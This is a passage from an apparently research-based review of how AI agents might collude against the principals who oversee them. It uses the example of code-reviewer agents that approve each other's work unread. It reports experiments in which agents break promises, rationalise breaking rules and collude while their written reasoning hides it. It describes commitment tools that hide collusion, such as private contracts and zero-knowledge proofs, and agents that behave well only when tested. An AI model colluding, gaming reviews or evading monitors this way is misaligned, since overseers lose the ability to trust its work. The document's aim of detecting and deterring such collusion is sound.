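- **Reputation:** partners change each round, but players can see how their partner acted before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose their moves under rules it has announced.
- **Contract:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

The agents wrote the contracts and the mediator's rules themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that scored best.

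| Method | Mixed group of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

A and B could use such a contract too. Suppose it requires an agent that checks honestly to give 2 points to a partner that approved its code unread. An agent that broke the deal by checking would then get 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of the 2 from keeping it. Its partner would get −1 + 2 = 1 point instead of the 0 from checking too. Each agent would therefore do better to approve, whatever the other did.

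The contract's advantage over repetition almost disappears once users have switched to better-scoring models. Agents that meet often may therefore gain little from a contract, as the theory of repeated games suggests. Contracts have a much larger advantage over reputation, where agents deal with a new partner each time. A deposit should also help colluders most in that setting.

Contracts also produced unequal results. In the mixed group, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56%. Such gaps might make some agents less willing to sign binding agreements.

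### Would copies of one model need a contract?

Copies of one model might not need a contract to collude if each thinks the other will probably choose as it does. If A thinks B will make the same choice with probability *q*, A expects 2*q* − (1 − *q*) points from approving unread and 3(1 − *q*) from checking honestly. Approving is therefore better if *q* is above two-thirds. Not everyone accepts this reasoning, since A's choice doesn't cause B's and A gets more points from checking whatever B does.

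Some evidence suggests that similar models coordinate more easily. Cahyono cites *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which found that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice without communicating.

But two copies of a model can make the same choice and both cheat. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, the newer models almost always refused to cooperate, and the pairings included each model with itself. Wyse and colleagues' main experiment paired only copies of the same model, and they still broke many promises. The argument for cooperation also requires agents to know that they face a copy. Agents that knew this, perhaps from a certificate, might behave differently.

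So far, similarity between agents looks like a poor substitute for a contract when each agent could gain by cheating, but it may be enough when they want the same outcome.

### No test of a contract against a principal

None of these experiments gave agents an enforceable contract to use against a principal. Christoffersen and colleagues, like Tewolde and colleagues, studied games in which cooperation benefits the players and no outsider relies on them to compete. Sajja and colleagues studied a customer and a supplier doing honest business. Wyse and colleagues left collusion to future work. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares binding agreements with ones that agents can leave with one round's notice, but its agents use them in situations such as a bank run, where an agreement to keep money in the bank can prevent a collapse.

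The payoffs give some reason to expect similar results when agents cooperate against a principal. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma face the same payoffs whether or not their cooperation hurts somebody else. If agents cared only about their scores, a contract that helped them cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' games would also help A and B approve each other's code.

However, agents' choices may also depend on who gets hurt. Two of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested refused a tool described as unfair, so an agent might refuse a contract that plainly cheats its principal. That protection could be weak, because the same two models often accepted the tool when it was described neutrally, and a collusive contract could be described neutrally too. A rule against signing side contracts might help, but the agents in the mutual-checking game had a clear rule and rationalized not following it.

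Researchers could test this by changing the mutual-checking game so that each agent earns more if it rejects while its partner accepts, then offering an enforceable contract to only some pairs. If pairs with a contract approved more unchecked work, that would be the first direct evidence that commitment technology helps AI agents collude against an overseer.

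## How can overseers detect or break up collusion that rests on commitments?

A deal that rests on a deposit can leave more evidence than one that rests on trust, which may exist only in the agents' expectations. The deposit requires money, rules for paying it out and someone to hold it, and each of these can leave a record. If A and B put down deposits, money leaves accounts that the company may control. The rules are in the contract's code, which both agents have signed with their keys. If B asks for proof of which program A runs, A's hardware produces a signed report. An issuer of certificates can also keep a list of the agents that requested them.

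Such a record is stronger evidence of collusion when the agents have no plausible honest reason for it. Two code reviewers have no reason to pay each other, so the company could investigate after a single payment. Firms in a market use escrow every day, so an overseer there would have to know the terms to recognize collusion.

### Contracts and tacit understandings

Tacit collusion can leave little evidence, as an experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) shows. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices in a simulated market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. They were told only to maximize profit, and they charged $1.67 on average and earned 44% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

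The researchers could move this share from 1% to 78% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it reasoned. A language model that read the agents' written reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32–34% at every setting, and none of a panel of seven models tracked the change. The researchers created this gap between reasoning and behavior artificially, so the reasoning of unmodified agents may reveal more. Still, an overseer can't rely on the agents' written reasoning to reveal a plan to collude.

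A side contract has to be explicit, because a program can penalize cheating only if the contract defines what counts as cheating. An overseer who obtains the text can therefore read the agreement instead of inferring it from prices or verdicts.

Overseers lose much of this advantage when privacy technology hides a contract's terms from everyone but the parties. If the contract runs inside secure hardware, or the agents use zero-knowledge proofs to show each other that they kept the deal, an overseer may learn only that a contract exists. An overseer that controls the agents' accounts can still see when money moved and how much. If it controls neither the accounts nor the hardware, it may see nothing and have to judge the agents by results, as with tacit collusion.

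### What agents' logs record

Many designs for AI agents include an append-only log, which its keeper can add to but can't change unnoticed. For each action, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* would log the agent, its model, the time, the tool it used and a hash of the details it gave the tool. Such a log could show that A used an escrow service on a certain day, but not how much it paid or to whom.

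*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out a similar gap in a draft internet standard. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. If a company banned payments between reviewers, its auditors couldn't tell from these fields whether an agent had broken the rule.

The overseer also has to compare the logs of different agents, since each agent's actions may look harmless in isolation. Li, Niu and colleagues (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026) built a system for supercomputers that raises an alert when one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards. Comparing logs is harder across companies because no standard for sharing them is widely adopted, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

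Overseers can break up a deal by reading the agents' messages. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents in their software-ticket test to collude over a private channel. In half of the runs, a monitor read the channel and posted anything suspicious where the whole team could see it. With the monitor, the colluders' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, though with 40 pairs of runs the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1. The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even if it hurt no one, so a company that used this rule would also expose a lot of ordinary teamwork.

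### A public log of commitments

Website security offers a model for making commitments public. A website's certificate identifies a cryptographic key as belonging to that site, so an impostor with a false certificate could pose as the site. Under a system called certificate transparency, browsers accept a certificate only with proof that it is in a public log. The site's owner can search the log for certificates they never requested. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) analyzes this system mathematically.

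Overseers don't have to trust the log's keeper. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the keeper supplies the hashes that lead from it to the root, about 20 of them in a log of a million entries. The keeper can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for AI agents' actions, cites a design in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes.

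*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes something closer to a log of commitments. Before joining a shared task, an agent would have to disclose a signed document listing the limits it works under, and a blockchain would store the document's hash. However, the document covers only an agent's promises about its own conduct. To expose side contracts, a log would also have to include agents' agreements with each other.

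Colluders would also need a reason to log their contracts. Website certificates are logged because browsers reject those that aren't. Escrow services could likewise refuse to hold deposits for unlogged contracts, but on a public blockchain nobody could impose this rule on everyone.

Publishing every contract would expose business secrets, and it could help cartels by showing rivals each other's terms. Cheval and colleagues describe transparent decryption, which might avoid both problems. Firms would log their contracts in encrypted form, and several trustees would each hold part of the key. The trustees would decrypt a contract only after the request to decrypt it was also in the log. A regulator could then read a suspicious contract, and the firm would be able to find out.

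### Screens and random re-checks

A screen is a statistical test that flags behavior more likely under collusion than under independent action. It relies on results, so it can work even if the overseer never finds a contract. Idowu and colleagues review how authorities use such tests. Electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and for producers that hold back capacity at the same time. In public procurement, researchers have trained programs to recognize cartels from how bids are distributed and how the winners rotate. Programs trained on one country's cases also worked in others, and some could detect a cartel that included only some of the bidders.

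A binding agreement may change which screens detect collusion. A cartel held together by threats may have occasional price wars, as in Green and Porter's model. If a deposit deters all cheating, the price wars disappear, and the overseer should look instead for unusually steady prices.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested screens combined with fines in *Institutional AI*. Pairs of language models ran firms that could collude by dividing products between them. Some received a written ban on collusion. A program monitored others for four warning signs, such as firms changing output together or specializing in different products, and could issue warnings, take 35% to 100% of a round's profit, or suspend a firm. The table gives the results of 90 runs under each set of rules.

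| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44% | 76,711 |
| Screens and fines | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The drop in severe collusion probably overstates the benefit to customers. The researchers measured collusion by specialization and market concentration, two of the signs that the program punished firms for, and the firms received notices about what it monitored. Profits fell by only 16%, and fines may explain part of that.

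Small fines may do little to reduce collusion. In the experiment with DeepSeek's model, another copy of the model set fines that usually came to a few percent of profits. The firms still earned 39% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 44% without fines, a difference well within the margin of error.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend auditing some cases at random, so that agents can't learn when to behave. Suppose the company re-checks a share *q* of approved code and takes *F* points from any reviewer that approved it unread. Mutual approval is then worth 2 − *qF* points to each agent. With a penalty of 40 points, re-checking just over 5% of approvals makes that value negative. As in the example of the cloud providers, no deposit can make such a deal worthwhile.

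This calculation assumes that a re-check reveals whether the reviewer read the code. If it reveals only missed faults, and 13% of submissions contain a fault, the company has to re-check about 38% of approvals for the same effect. It can re-check fewer if it keeps records of whether reviewers opened and tested the code. A heavy penalty for every missed fault would also punish honest reviewers, who sometimes overlook one.

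### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that 1% of agreements between agents are collusive, and that a screening test flags 95% of those but also 5% of honest agreements. Out of 10,000 agreements, 100 are collusive, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged agreements, or 16%, are collusive.

In general, if *b* is the share of agreements that are collusive, *s* the share of those that the screen catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

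*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows what would improve the result.

| Screen | Collusive agreements flagged | Honest agreements flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 5% false alarms | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Catches all, 5% false alarms | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Catches 95%, 0.5% false alarms | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| Two independent screens like the one in the first row, and both must flag | about 90 | about 25 | 78% |

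Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching the last few colluders. Two price-based screens will tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain in the last row requires different kinds of evidence. A suspicious price pattern together with an unexplained deposit would be much more convincing than two suspicious price patterns.

If the overseer blocked every flagged agreement, it would stop about five honest deals for each collusive one. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest that a weak flag should lead only to closer scrutiny, and that penalties should require stronger evidence. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the program worked this way. It suspended a firm only if the warning signs had lasted long enough, and it rejected 244 requests that didn't meet this requirement.

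False alarms are less of a problem where collusion is common. If half of all pairs of reviewers colluded, 95% of the flags from the same screen would be correct.

### Leniency for companies

Authorities can also get evidence from the colluders. Under leniency programs, the first member of a cartel to report it receives immunity or a reduced penalty. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN had revealed the cartel and received full immunity. Idowu and colleagues report that this saved it a fine of around €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

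The truck case shows how large the reward for confessing can be, but not whether the authorities would have found the cartel anyway. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) analyzed American cases, and its results were consistent with leniency both exposing more cartels and deterring new ones.

A deposit gives members a reason not to confess. Suppose a firm would lose its deposit *d* and future cartel profits *G* by confessing, and would otherwise have a chance *p* of paying a fine *F*. It does better to confess if

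*d* + *G* < *pF*.

If a firm faces a fine of €1.2 billion and a 20% chance of getting caught, immunity is worth €240 million to it. If it thinks another member is about to confess and puts the chance at 90%, immunity is worth €1.08 billion. To stop members from confessing at that point, a cartel would need far larger deposits than it needs to deter price cuts, and large deposits are harder to explain to an auditor.

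Formal contracts also make confessions easier to check. An informer can hand over the text of the contract, and the authorities can verify the signatures. If a log contains the contract's hash, they can also confirm that the text is the original.

Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal to protect cartel members that simply cut their prices. An authority would guarantee the revenue of the first pricing agent to undercut the others, but only if the others retaliated. If every agent believed the promise, all would race to cut prices and the authority would never have to pay. Against a cartel with deposits, the guarantee would also have to cover the agent's forfeited deposit.

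### Leniency for AI agents

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a leniency scheme for groups of AI-run robots. Each agent gives the system's manager a deposit *D* when it joins. If *n* agents collude and one reports the others, the reporting agent receives the other *n* − 1 deposits. Like the Traitor's contract, the scheme pays informers with the colluders' own money.

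Liu and colleagues recommend setting *D* to half of the honest profit from all the group's tasks, which is what each of two colluders would earn if they took over every task and did the work. With 100 tasks that each pay 10 and cost 6 to perform, *D* would be 200. But this formula leaves out what agents save by skipping the work, as colluding reviewers do when they approve code without reading it. Two agents that took over all 100 tasks and skipped them would earn 500 each, so *D* would have to be at least 500.

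Colluders can cancel the reward by making deposits of their own that are larger than (*n* − 1)*D*. Liu and colleagues respond by hiding the informer's identity. The informer signs its report with a ring signature, which proves that someone in the group signed without showing who, and collects the reward at a one-time address. This helps less when there are only two colluders, because the one that didn't report knows the other did. It also doesn't protect the informer from a side contract that destroys everyone's deposit after any report. An overseer with the power to seize the colluders' deposits could use them to compensate the informer.

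To discourage false accusations, the scheme requires an informer to put down a further deposit of *D*, which it loses if the accused agents don't then behave as it reported. In simulations and tests in a physical environment, groups under this scheme performed about as well as groups without collusion.

The scheme assumes that agents want to maximize their own payoff. An AI agent will value immunity only if its training or instructions lead it to protect something a penalty would take away, such as its score, access to tools or place in the system. An agent has little to lose from exclusion if it runs for only one task, or if its operator can erase its record by resetting or copying it.

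The agent must also recognize that it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues doubt that it always will, because an agent may have learned a collusive habit without representing it as collusion. This is less of a problem with side contracts, since an agent that has signed one can at least report its terms. Rewards can also backfire if agents take turns colluding and reporting each other for the money.

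None of the colluding agents in Cahyono's experiment lied to the auditor, so a principal may not need to reward honesty. But these agents had little reason to lie, because telling the truth lowered only their partners' scores.

When the agents work for rival firms, a firm that wants immunity has to tell its agent to report offers to collude, and an employee has to read the report in time for the firm to come forward first.

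### Limiting what agents know about each other

An overseer can try to prevent deals instead of uncovering them. Auction designers often recommend sealed bids over open bidding, because sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they notice. When container shipping lines appeared to signal price increases through public announcements, the European Commission had them stop publishing price plans that didn't bind them. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI agents, such as delayed or combined reports on what others did, and names that change over time.

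The company could hide the authors' names from its reviewers. Suppose it has ten agents, A reviews code from the other nine equally often, and A has a deal only with B. Since A can't tell which code is B's, it has to approve everything unread to keep the deal. A loses one point with each approval, and B gains three points in one case out of nine, so together they lose an average of two-thirds of a point per review. A deal like this produces a net gain only if at least five of the ten agents join.

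Hiding names makes honest work harder too, because reviewers can't ask authors questions or learn which agents tend to make which mistakes. Partial secrecy may also fail. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, some programs could sustain cooperation even when they knew little about each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that restricting messages may leave an agent with no way to report a deal.

The company can still keep a full record of who wrote and reviewed what, make it available to the overseer, and withhold it from the agents.

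### Controlling money, keys and the mix of agents

A principal that holds all the money and controls what the agents can sign with their keys can block both deposits and contracts. But an agent that needs approval for each payment can't quickly book a trip or buy data. These controls also rule out useful commitments, such as the assurance contracts that Chan and colleagues recommend.

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organization can keep all the keys and money only in the first kind of system. Organizations that share rules could agree to ban undisclosed deposits, but in an open environment each firm controls only its own agents.

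Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing model providers and training methods because agents with different origins are less likely to reach the same collusive choice without communicating. The principal may then have to pay several suppliers and use some weaker models. But diversity does little against a signed contract, because a deposit can bind any two models that understand the terms.

New participants can help break up collusion because existing agreements don't bind them. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided selling low-cost plans. After a fourth entered in 2012, all three launched cheaper brands. In a company, the newcomer could be an agent that accepts only verified evidence, like the one Luo and colleagues trained. But if the principal keeps adding or rotating agents, it loses some of what the agents have learned about the job and each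 other.

Cahyono found that replacing one agent may not end collusion that has already started. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in his tests, but it would also erase any useful experience they had.

### Votes that nobody can prove

A secret ballot makes buying votes risky, because the seller can take the money and vote as they like. Electronic voting can lose this protection if it gives voters a receipt they can show a buyer. On a public blockchain, anyone may be able to see the vote.

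Some voting systems protect against vote buying by letting voters change their votes in secret. In Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, a system for Ethereum, voters send encrypted votes and can secretly replace the key that makes a vote valid. A buyer that sees someone cast a vote can't tell whether it will count. An operator counts the votes and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct. The operator can read the votes, so voters have to trust it not to reveal them.

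The company could apply the same idea to code reviews. Suppose three agents review each submission, two approvals are enough, and the authors learn only whether their code passed. If B's code fails, B can't prove that A voted against it, so a contract would have no fair basis for taking a particular reviewer's deposit. B might still notice over many submissions that its code fails more often than expected, but that is weak evidence against any one reviewer. The drawback is that B can't find out what was wrong with its code unless the company passes on the reviewers' comments without names.

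These systems keep A from proving how it voted, but A may still be able to prove how it will vote. If remote attestation shows B that a fixed program casts A's votes, B doesn't need to see the votes. The company therefore also has to control which programs its reviewers run and who receives attestation reports about those programs.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring AI agents to pass a test before they make decisions that affect markets. The test would measure the prices and profits that an agent achieves in simulated markets, not its stated intentions. To pass, an agent would have to set prices close to the competitive level. It would face many kinds of partner, including copies of itself and agents known to collude. The tests would stay secret and change often, so developers couldn't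 train an agent to pass them. Further training or additional instructions would void the certificate.

The paper answers several objections. Competition law tolerates tacit collusion among people partly because they find it hard to sustain, and AI agents may not have that difficulty. Regulators could treat high prices as evidence of collusion under existing law, but high prices can have innocent causes. Although simulated markets are simpler than real ones, the paper argues that features of real markets, such as stable demand and repeated dealings, may make collusion easier.

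The evidence is weaker than the proposal's title suggests. The main experiments used a small model in a market with two sellers. Telling that model not to collude raised its average price to $1.90, apparently because the instruction made it worse at setting prices. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. A ban on all uncertified agents would be a heavy burden if some models can follow a rule against collusion.

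Certification would also be slow and costly for firms that often change their agents, since each change could require another test. A certificate that covered many uses would reduce this cost but provide less information about any one of them.

An agent might also recognize the test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only when being tested. The paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, since its written reasoning may not reveal them.

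The agents in these experiments had no way to make binding agreements with each other. An agent that sets competitive prices on its own might still accept an enforceable contract to raise them. To cover this danger, a certificate would have to include tests in which another agent offers such a contract.

### Whom to punish, and for what

Even if an overseer proves that agents colluded, it may not know who is responsible. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem. The collusion might result from how a developer trained the model, how a firm adapted it or how a platform arranged the market. A signed contract shows which keys made the agreement, and so which firm to investigate, but not whether anyone at the firm knew about it.

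Copied identities make penalties harder to enforce. If a regulator bans one model, its developer could change 1% of the model's parameters and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues say there is no agreed point at which a changed agent becomes a new one. An overseer can partly avoid this question by collecting a deposit from the operator, because it can keep the money as a penalty whatever the operator later does with the agent. However, requiring a deposit would make it harder for operators with little cash to take part.

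The overseer also has to tell collusion from good teamwork. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties might make agents avoid useful cooperation, while weak ones would let harmful deals through. They recommend comparing agents' behavior with what is normal in each field, but in a new market perhaps nobody knows what normal competition looks like.

The company in the code-review example has an easier task because it can write the rule itself. It could let A and B share notes on the code but forbid any agreement that makes one agent's verdict depend on the other's. An auditor could apply that rule to the text of a side contract without judging what either agent intended.
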